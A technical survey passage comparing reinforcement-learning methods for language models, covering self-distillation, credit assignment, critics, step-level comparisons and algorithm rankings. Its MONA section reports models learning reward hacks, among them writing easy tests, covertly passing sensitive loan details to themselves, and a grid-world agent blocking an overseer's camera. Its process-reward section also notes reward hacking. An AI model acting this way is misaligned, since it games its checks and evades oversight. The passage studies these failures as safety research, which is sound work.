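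$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The symbol sg means that no gradient flows through the teacher's side. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

On competitive programming problems, with error messages as feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved GRPO, averaged over three seeds. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts. On very hard problems, where fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts contained a solution, SDPO found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. GRPO can't learn from such a problem until an attempt succeeds.

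When the only feedback is pass or fail, SDPO uses a successful attempt from the same group as the hint. With this method, accuracy on science questions and tool use averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. This version helps little on problems where success is rarest, because if all eight attempts in a group fail, there is no solution to use as a hint. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes a variant, SD-Zero, in which the model instead revises its answer after learning whether it was right.

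Feedback may add nothing when the reward is already informative. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used self-distillation to train a 120-billion-parameter model to write fast GPU code, a task with finely graded rewards. The model scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it, and feedback lowered the score in each of three runs.

Hints can also teach the model to act on information it won't have in use. If an agent's hint reveals that the keys are in the third drawer, the teacher's probabilities favour opening that drawer at once, and the student learns to guess instead of search. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents SERL, a method for agents in which the task reward determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the teacher is used mainly to adjust by how much. SERL succeeded on 90.0% of household tasks in the ALFWorld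 simulator, 14.7 percentage points more than GRPO. But if every attempt fails, GRPO's advantage is zero, so multiplying it by the teacher's adjustment has no effect, and only a small additional distillation term provides a signal.

All these experiments used tasks with checkable results. The same approach could also help train tone, where a reviewer's note such as "you dismissed the user's worry" contains more information than a low score. It could help train refusals too, with the developer's written policy as the hint, but copying the model's probabilities would be useful only if the model interpreted the policy correctly.

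### Problems that stay unsolved

A model can find a correct answer and still not learn from it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if all three runs agreed.

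| Model | No correct answer found | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

The runs already used GRPO with dynamic sampling, and further remedies also failed to make the unlearnable problems learnable. Chen and colleagues reused old correct answers so that every group of eight contained exactly one. They also tried groups of 64, a higher clipping limit, no KL penalty, and starting with the easier problems. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions didn't work either, so a lack of correct answers was not the only obstacle. Practice problems written by GPT-5 helped only slightly, and the gains looked like memorisation.

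Many of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. One solution muddled a volume calculation, multiplied by an unrelated fraction and still arrived at the right number. A verifier that checks only the answer rewards such reasoning, even though it doesn't help with other problems. Consistent with this, the updates from correct answers to unlearnable problems pointed in unusual directions compared with those from other problems.

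Chen and colleagues suggest further training on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning. Models given 20 billion extra tokens of this training had more similar updates across problems, but the experiment didn't test whether they later solved the unlearnable ones. The study covered only small models and mathematical tasks.

These results are relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and after training it solves the first in 95% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 3.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@64 falls from 84% to 50%.

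Chen and colleagues credit Yue and colleagues with first showing, in 2025, that pass@k can fall after reinforcement learning. In contrast, they also cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that models learn to combine skills they had learned separately in fine-tuning, and Sun, Cao and colleagues, who found that models could learn to solve problems they had never solved in any sampled attempt if the rewards were fine-grained enough.

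The two sides partly describe different training signals. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes sometimes, so it tends to sharpen existing abilities. Still, skills it strengthens on one problem may combine to solve another. Partial credit can lead a model step by step to answers it would never have sampled at the start, and a teacher model can supply knowledge the student lacks. For tone and refusals, sharpening may be most of what developers need, because an ordinary chat model can already write a sympathetic reply or decline a request.

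## Long decision horizons

Suppose an assistant handles a refund request in ten steps, and at the seventh it emails the customer's bank details to the wrong person. The other nine steps are correct, but the attempt fails. If three of eight attempts at this request succeed, GRPO gives the failed one an advantage of −0.77 and applies it to every token in all ten steps. The update makes the nine correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

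Correct steps penalized in a failed attempt are rewarded when they appear in successful attempts, and this offsets some of the penalty. The number of attempts needed depends on how many decisions share one outcome.

### Whether one score per response is enough

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a single score for the whole response is enough. They assume that each token earns a true reward that can't be observed, and that the reward model's score is the sum of these token rewards. They prove that the policy gradient computed from this sum equals, on average, the gradient computed from the token rewards themselves. This is because rewards earned before a token can't depend on it, so they act as a baseline and add nothing to the gradient on average. The theorem covers the REINFORCE and actor-critic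 families, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO.

An estimate of a step's advantage can be right on average and still be too noisy to learn from. Suppose the refund assistant takes ten steps, gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, and fails if it makes any mistake. It then succeeds in 35% of all attempts and in 39% of attempts where a given step is right, so a correct step has an average advantage of about +0.04. But the outcomes of attempts with that correct step have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the trainer would need about 630 such attempts before the average advantage was two standard errors above zero. With twenty steps, it would need about 2,600.

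A perfect critic would remove most of this noise. The assistant has a 66% chance of success after six correct steps and no chance after the misdirected email, so the seventh step gets an advantage of −0.66. The first six steps each get between +0.04 and +0.07, and the last three get zero because they can no longer change the outcome.

He and colleagues conjecture that the baseline from PPO's critic reduces variance better than those of the critic-free methods, and they predict that PPO may outperform GRPO and RLOO on a wider range of tasks.

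Asadulaev and colleagues ask why GRPO works well when classical theory predicts that critic-free methods should fail at long-range credit assignment. Their explanation relies on gradients that flow backwards through attention. Those gradients can't capture how an action changed a web page or a customer's reply, so the explanation fits long reasoning better than agent tasks.

### How generalised advantage estimation treats distant outcomes

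With no discounting and a single reward *R* that arrives *n* tokens later, the formula for PPO's generalised advantage estimation rearranges to

$$A_t = \lambda^{n} R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

For a token n steps before the outcome, the outcome has a direct weight of λⁿ, and the rest of the weight goes to the critic's predictions at later tokens. At λ = 0.95, a common setting in games and robotics, an outcome 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, while predictions for the next 14 tokens get about half of the total weight. The outcome then influences early tokens almost entirely through what the critic has learned. This does no harm if the critic is accurate, but if the critic has just started training, the policy mostly learns from the critic's errors.

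VC-PPO and VAPO, both from 2025, try to prevent this failure. VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change, so the first policy updates don't depend on an untrained network. It also sets λ = 1 in the critic's training targets, so the critic learns from the actual outcome at every position instead of from its own later predictions. VAPO adds a λ for the policy that depends on response length, so the outcome still affects the early tokens of long responses. It also borrows several features from DAPO, including the higher upper clipping limit.

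Small changes in λ have large effects at these lengths. In a response of 8,192 tokens, λ = 0.999 gives the outcome a weight of only 0.03% at the first token. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) chose λ = 0.999888 to keep that weight at about 40%. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, this setting earned clearly more reward than λ = 1, averaged over two runs. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's developers reported comparing only 0.95 and 1.0 for long responses. Testing only those two values would miss the useful range and make critics look worse than they are.

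A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the outcome's direct weight in the same way, to (γλ)ⁿ, but it also changes the objective. Changing λ leaves the objective alone, and with a perfect critic any λ gives the correct average gradient. At γ = 0.95 per step, success is worth 0.77 if it is five steps away and 0.36 if it is twenty. Discounting can discourage an agent from taking unnecessary steps, but it also gives the refund assistant a reason to skip an identity check.

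### Generative, categorical and privileged critics

Even a well-trained critic may lack the capacity to judge a half-finished solution. An ordinary critic reads the text once and outputs a number, but predicting success may require working through the rest of the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter Qwen model would succeed. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and the error varied sharply between random seeds.

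Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution and then rates its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution. Shan and colleagues first trained the critic on reasoning written by GPT-5, then rewarded it for accurate predictions. The second stage was essential, since GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 on this task and the trained 8-billion-parameter critic had 0.051. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random choice. Even the generative critic is therefore only a rough guide to single steps.

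*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the ordinary one-pass critic but changes its output. It divides the range of possible rewards into 101 bins and trains the critic to spread probability over the bins near the observed outcome. PPO then uses the mean of this distribution as it would use an ordinary critic's prediction. Ordinary critics in these experiments tended to overestimate the chance of success. If the true chance is 30% and the critic predicts 60%, a failure gets an advantage of −0.6 and a success +0.4, instead of −0.3 and +0.7. On problems from AIME 2024, the ordinary critic gave failures an average advantage of −0.60 and successes +0.23, while the new critic gave them about −0.46 and +0.46. At λ = 1, such overestimates add noise to the gradient but don't bias it.

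| Critic and test | Critic-free method | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, six mathematics benchmarks | 50.2 (GRPO) | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Categorical, five mathematics competitions | 16.0 (DAPO) | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Categorical, seven search question sets | 43.6 (DAPO) | 44.9 | 47.1 |

In both mathematics tests, an ordinary critic did not meaningfully outperform a group baseline. The generative critic's 1.7-point lead over GRPO comes mainly from two of the six benchmarks, and each of its training iterations needs about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. The categorical critic changes only the output layer and the loss, so it should add little computation to PPO. Sorting outcomes into bins isn't enough on its own, since a version that put all the probability in one bin averaged 14.9 in the mathematics competitions, below ordinary PPO.

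A critic can also use information that the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics the correct answer to a puzzle, the completed Sudoku grid, or the other attempts at the same problem with their rewards. At λ = 1, this doesn't bias the gradient as long as, given the preceding text, the extra information is independent of the token whose advantage the critic helps compute. In the refund task, the critic can receive the correct email address from the start. It must not receive the complaint that arrives after the email, because a baseline that depended on the complaint would cancel part of the penalty for the mistake.

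The restriction makes using hints safer than self-distillation because the hint only improves the critic's predictions, and the agent still has to get its reward without seeing the hint. For a conversation, the hint could be the rubric that a judge will apply at the end.

In tests with 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, training with the privileged critic led to higher reward than training with an ordinary critic or a group mean wherever Venkatraman and colleagues compared all three. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn. The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on this task, probably because judging a move required solving much of the puzzle. The comparison with the group mean used the same number of rollouts but not the same total computation, and the critics needed their own GPUs.

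Developers can hedge against a bad critic by mixing it with the group baseline. TETHER, from the same work, uses

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\mathrm{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

where *b*ᴸᴼᴼ is the leave-one-out mean of the other attempts' rewards. The trainer starts with ρ = 0 and adjusts it according to how well each part predicted rewards in earlier batches. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on two of them, including formal proofs in Lean, matched it on one and remained behind on Sudoku.

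Larger groups wouldn't replace a critic, because they only improve the estimate of the model's chance of success at the start of the task. If a model succeeds half the time, going from 8 to 16 attempts reduces the typical error of that estimate, the leave-one-out mean, from 0.19 to 0.13. The critic's advantage is that it tracks how the chance of success changes after the start.

### Extra rollouts from intermediate states

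VinePPO (2025) estimates the value of intermediate points in a response without a critic network. It samples several continuations from each point and averages their rewards. These estimates are unbiased, but Shan and colleagues note that they greatly increase the compute needed for training.

For a ten-step task, running ten continuations from each of the nine intermediate states takes as many steps as 45 complete attempts. At a success rate of 50%, each estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.16. This is precise enough to detect the misdirected email, which lowers the probability of success by 0.66, but not to measure the increase of 0.04 to 0.07 from each correct step.

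The trainer must also be able to restore the intermediate state. This is trivial for a mathematical solution, which is only text, and possible for many simulators. But the trainer can't undo a real email that an agent has sent, or return a live user to the third turn of a conversation without any memory of the later turns.

### Comparing actions at repeated states

GiGPO (2025) gets step-level comparisons from rollouts that the trainer already has. When several attempts at a task reach the same state, such as a closed drawer in the same kitchen, GiGPO compares the discounted returns that followed and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage:

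$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \omega\, \frac{G_{i,t} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here *G* is the return from that step onwards, μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at state *s*, and ω sets the weight of the step-level part. The method needs states that recur. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. States often recur in both benchmarks.

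| Algorithm | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 75.5% | 52.1% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 52.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 87.5% | 90.8% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| ECPO | 92.7% | 91.9% | 71.9% | 74.7% |

GiGPO beats GRPO by 6 to 15 points, a much larger gap than those between critics on mathematics. Even with a critic, PPO scores lower than GiGPO in every comparison, although the table doesn't include PPO with the newer critics.

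When an action has been tried only a few times from a state, luck can make it look better than it is. Li and colleagues describe a state that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A and six of those succeeded, while one took action B and succeeded. GiGPO's step-level term gives each success +0.38 and the one failure −2.65, so action A averages −0.05 and action B gets +0.38 from a single attempt. The share of states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a more confident policy rarely tries the alternatives.

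ECPO, the correction Li and colleagues propose, pulls the estimates for rarely tried actions towards the state's average. It also gives less weight to states where attempts that took the same action had very different outcomes. In the example, the lower weight provides nearly all the protection, cutting action B's bonus to about +0.03. Pulling the estimates towards the average does little here because ECPO rescales the results afterwards.

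*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how much weight the step-level comparison should have. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whole-episode credit alone reached 85.9% and step-level credit alone 84.6%, while the best fixed mixture reached 93.1%. Giving step-level credit more weight where the model's response was unusually surprising raised this to 96.9%. Shuffling those weights among the steps of each attempt lowered it to 88.5%, so the gain depended on which steps received more weight.

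These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from one trained model per setting, at the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation tasks. Papers in this literature also often copy baseline results from earlier work. Three of the four GRPO results in the table are identical, including the standard deviations, to results that the same paper quotes from the original GiGPO work, so Li and colleagues probably didn't rerun every baseline.

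GiGPO can fail badly when states rarely recur. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, trained a small Gemma model to answer research questions by browsing. On GAIA, a benchmark of such questions, the model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. A lack of repeated states should only make GiGPO behave like GRPO, so something else must have gone wrong. In related runs on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO produced the shortest attempts of any training method. The few comparisons GiGPO could make may have favoured stopping early. However, GiGPO beat GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter model, 38.2% to 33.3%.

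Self-Credit, a method from Yin and colleagues, matches similar turns instead of identical states. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. Self-Credit strengthens the advantage of turns cited by at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and increases the penalty for turns cited only by failed attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, and the Gemma model reached 39.2% on GAIA.

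Part of the BrowseComp-Plus gain comes from summarising, since summaries without step-level credit reached 36.9%. The citations also matter, because replacing them with random ones lowered the result to 38.6%. The test set has only 83 questions, so each one changes the score by more than a percentage point. Self-Credit depends on the agent taking similar actions in different attempts, which is common in searches but much less common in conversations, where each reply changes what the user says next.

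### Hindsight credit

A successful attempt can help to identify the steps that led to it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model the successful final state and ask how likely each earlier action now looks. In theory, an action deserves credit in proportion to

$$\text{hindsight ratio} = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation and outcome})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})}$$

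where *P* is the probability that the model gives the action. If finding the keys in the third drawer makes "open the third drawer" much more likely in hindsight, that action gets extra credit. The method, HCAPO, adds this to GRPO's advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

HCAPO needs a model that can identify which actions contributed to an outcome. It also only approximates the ratio, dividing an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability in the same attempt rather than by the action's original probability. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight, and hindsight raises a decisive action's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The exact ratios are 1 and 2.5. If the average in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO's ratios are 1.5 and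 0.83, which favours the routine action.

The method also can't locate the mistake in the refund example. It multiplies the ratio by the return, which is zero for a failed attempt, so the hindsight term is zero for both the wrong email and the correct steps around it. Hindsight credit therefore helps most when the policy already succeeds fairly often.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt instead of only the result, so it can penalise the misdirected email directly, even in the first failed attempt. Earlier versions need training labels for individual steps, either from people or from many continuations of each partial solution, but more recent versions learn step scores from outcome labels alone.

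Step scores, unlike a critic's predictions at λ = 1, become part of the reward, so errors in them change what the policy learns to do. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.1 for every step that looks useful, and finishing the task earns 1. An agent that finishes in three such steps earns 1.3, but one that takes 15 useful-looking steps without finishing earns 1.5. Shan and colleagues describe process reward models as highly susceptible to reward hacking and often poor at generalising. The reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, and long attempts give the policy more chances to find the reward model's errors.

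For conversations, step scores may still be the most practical option, because a judge can detect a problem, such as the assistant dismissing a user's worry in its second turn, without the rest of the conversation. The usual precautions for learned rewards then apply at every turn.

### The Search-R1 comparison

Few studies compare PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE on the same agent task. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares them using Search-R1, a system that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each algorithm and tested it on seven question sets, four of which require combining several facts.

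| Algorithm | Reported average accuracy | Accuracy, multi-fact questions | Searches per question | Searches, single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.354 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.355 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.348 | 1.97 | 1.96 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE outperforms PPO with fewer searches and that GRPO was the least stable in training. The accuracy ranking appears to come from inconsistent averaging. PPO's 0.422 is the mean of its seven scores, while the figures for REINFORCE and GRPO match the average of two group means, one for single-fact and one for multi-fact questions. Averaging the seven scores for all three gives 0.425 for REINFORCE and 0.422 for both GRPO and PPO. The model trained with REINFORCE did search less than the one trained with PPO. The difference is largest on single-fact questions, where PPO's model searched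 about twice and the others about once.

*Start Classifying* found that PPO did slightly better than DAPO on the same seven question sets, so there is no evidence here that a critic hurts accuracy. But an agent that makes one or two searches has a short horizon, so the comparison can't show what happens over the 40 or so turns that some agents took on BrowseComp-Plus.

The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Xu and colleagues trained with PPO and gave partial credit for overlapping words, the model gradually stopped answering, because no answer and a wrong answer both scored zero. Penalties of 0.1 for leaving out a search and 0.1 for leaving out an answer raised average accuracy from 0.391 to 0.429. But a developer training for honesty would sometimes want an admission of ignorance to score higher than a wrong answer.

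### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Better long-range credit assignment also makes it easier for a policy to learn harmful plans that take several steps. An assistant might learn to ask customers vague questions early on because vague answers make its later work look correct. Each step seems harmless on its own, so an overseer may not notice the plan.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it. MONA trains it only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action:

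$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \mathrm{approval}(s_t, a_t)$$

The overseer judges whether each action seems like a good idea, considering its likely future effects, without waiting to see what happens. The policy then gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the preparation. If the overseer instead graded each action after seeing its results, the incentive would return.

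In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests. With MONA, the model received approval for the quality of its tests and didn't learn to make them easy. In another, a model rewrote loan applications to remove sensitive details and then made the lending decisions, with a reward based on biased past decisions. Ordinary training taught it to pass those details to itself in the rewritten text, and MONA prevented this.

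The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole under a camera. The designers wanted it to deliver one box, but it could earn more reward by blocking the camera and delivering others. The agent learned to do this when training rewarded distant consequences, but not when it was trained with MONA.

With MONA, the policy can only pursue long-term strategies that the overseer recognises as promising. In the grid world, the policy from ordinary training earned more measured reward, but only by cheating. On a task that offers no way to cheat, MONA would also miss good strategies that surprise the overseer, and an overseer with poor foresight would give the policy little guidance. This limitation is easier to accept for a customer-service assistant, whose developers can usually say what a good next turn looks like, than for a mathematics problem that nobody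 knows how to solve.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so a policy can still learn to take actions that merely look good to the overseer. Both language model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how well approval works for agents that take hundreds.

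## How stable algorithm rankings are across models and tasks

On TravelPlanner, the best algorithm seemed to change with the size of the model, and in the Search-R1 comparison, most of the ranking disappeared once all the averages were calculated the same way. Developers rarely have a comparison on their own model and task, so they usually have to guess how much will carry over from one on a small model solving mathematics problems.

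### A reversal between small and large models

Li (2026) tested algorithm rankings in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All runs used the same codebase, OXRL, and the same learning rate. Li trained every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at these problems, while supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions.

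The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems. The last column also accepts answers that are not in the required format.

| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
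| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

In Li's experiments, GRPO performed best at 1.5 billion parameters, with SimPO far behind. At 7 billion, SimPO performed best and supervised fine-tuning barely improved on the starting model. Li concludes that scale reverses the ranking, but the reversal applies only to supervised fine-tuning and offline preference methods. Li ran no online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

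Answer format explains part of the difference in rankings. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one, so strict scores at that size mostly measure formatting. Under the lenient rule, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO drops to fourth of five. SimPO probably does worse under this rule, even though it is more forgiving, because the rule takes the last number in a response, which is the wrong one if the model keeps writing after its answer. If each method gets the better of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point on each score.

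Under either rule, supervised fine-tuning still ranks first among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but last at 7 billion. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems may learn little from the reference solutions.

Li's SimPO settings were also unusual. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a chosen response satisfies the margin only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. With β = 2 and the same γ, the required difference is 0.25. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, used β values of 2 or more, so Li's results may not apply to SimPO as developers normally run it.

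Unlike most of the smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter models were also trained with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Li used them because full fine-tuning was too demanding for the hardware. The two approaches gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, which Li takes as evidence that size, rather than the adapters, caused the reversal. That is plausible, but it remains a guess without a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for comparison.

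A bug in the data-loading code made most repeated runs identical even when their random seeds differed. Li fixed the bug and repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but each 7-billion-parameter score effectively comes from a single run. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap twice as large as SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion.

### Nineteen variants of DPO

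Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 19 (a Bonferroni correction) because, without the correction, 19 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time even if all the variants were equally good. No variant did significantly better than plain DPO. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013, against a corrected threshold of 0.0026. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

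The absence of a significant winner is weaker evidence that the methods perform equally well than it seems. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, a variant would need a true lead of roughly seven points to pass the corrected test 80% of the time. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses across all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy reported for each.

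Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The study's other results suggest a larger effect. At 7 billion parameters, the scores of DPO and its three variants differed by up to 5.6 points. At 1.5 billion, replacing GRPO's token-by-token ratio with GSPO's whole-response ratio lowered accuracy by 18 points. The advice to start with plain DPO is still sensible, because nobody has shown that a particular variant is reliably better.

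### Training on one task and testing on another

At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of models trained with five of the algorithms spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The models ranked differently on MATH, but sampling error is about 0.6 points per score, so their order there is meaningless. On three tests of science questions and common sense, the trained models' averages spanned 0.47 points.

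Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But Li never trained a model on MATH or the general tests, so the narrow spreads on those tests show that training on school mathematics changed little else, whichever algorithm Li used. They don't show how far apart the algorithms would be after training on harder problems or on refusals.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, come closer to answering it, because they trained a separate model for each task. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless replies. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings. DPO ran online, so it wasn't limited to stored responses. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter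 judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The algorithms rank similarly on the two tasks. Across all the algorithms that Spangher and colleagues list, the rank correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. GRPO, online DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline do well on both tasks. IPO is the clearest exception, since it ties for second place on summaries but hardly beats the starting model on replies. With 200 prompts per comparison, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between GRPO's 68% and DPO's 69% is too small to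 show which is better.

The judge was also only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, even a perfect model would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO won 75% of the time, so the judge and the reward model used in training may share some biases, although luck could also explain the result.

### What the starting model changes

Spangher and colleagues used one model size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters only on mathematics, starting from both base models, which had only been pretrained, and versions that had already been post-trained.

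Several techniques helped either base models or post-trained models, but not both. Giving every token equal weight in the loss worked better for base models, while giving every response equal weight usually worked better for post-trained ones. Raising the upper clipping limit slowed the loss of variety in post-trained models and improved their accuracy, but it did little for base models and sometimes harmed them. The best limit also depended on model size. The smaller post-trained model kept improving as the limit rose to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the larger one did best at 0.28.

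The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depended on the difficulty of the data. The division made training unstable on easy problems, where nearly all the answers in a batch soon earned the same reward, but removing it made little difference on hard problems.

On base models, Liu and colleagues' simple combination of techniques, Lite PPO, beat both GRPO and DAPO. Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and weights all tokens equally. This result may not apply to chat assistants, which developers usually train from a post-trained model. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning improved post-trained models by only about two points, which leaves little room for one algorithm to outperform another. The published configuration also lists a single seed, so some of these differences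 may be due to chance.

Small comparisons of PPO and GRPO also disagree. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps, the two algorithms were within a percentage point of each other, at about 57%. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), which used models of 1 to 16 million parameters, PPO was much weaker than GRPO. It improved models that reasoned straight through a problem but harmed those that checked their own steps. The paper's explanation is that self-checking makes future reward harder for a small critic to predict.

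Which algorithm does better can also depend on the quality being measured. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, and another language model graded the ideas from 1 to 5. GRPO scored higher than PPO for novelty (4.14 to 3.56) and effectiveness (4.46 to 4.24), but lower for feasibility (3.82 to 4.09).

*Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that PPO scored 85.7% on GSM8K, against 81.2% for GRPO and 79.8% for DPO. However, the policy in that experiment appears to configure a team of agents instead of writing the answers itself. The result is therefore poor evidence about training a language model, even though Li used the same benchmark.

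### Final level and speed

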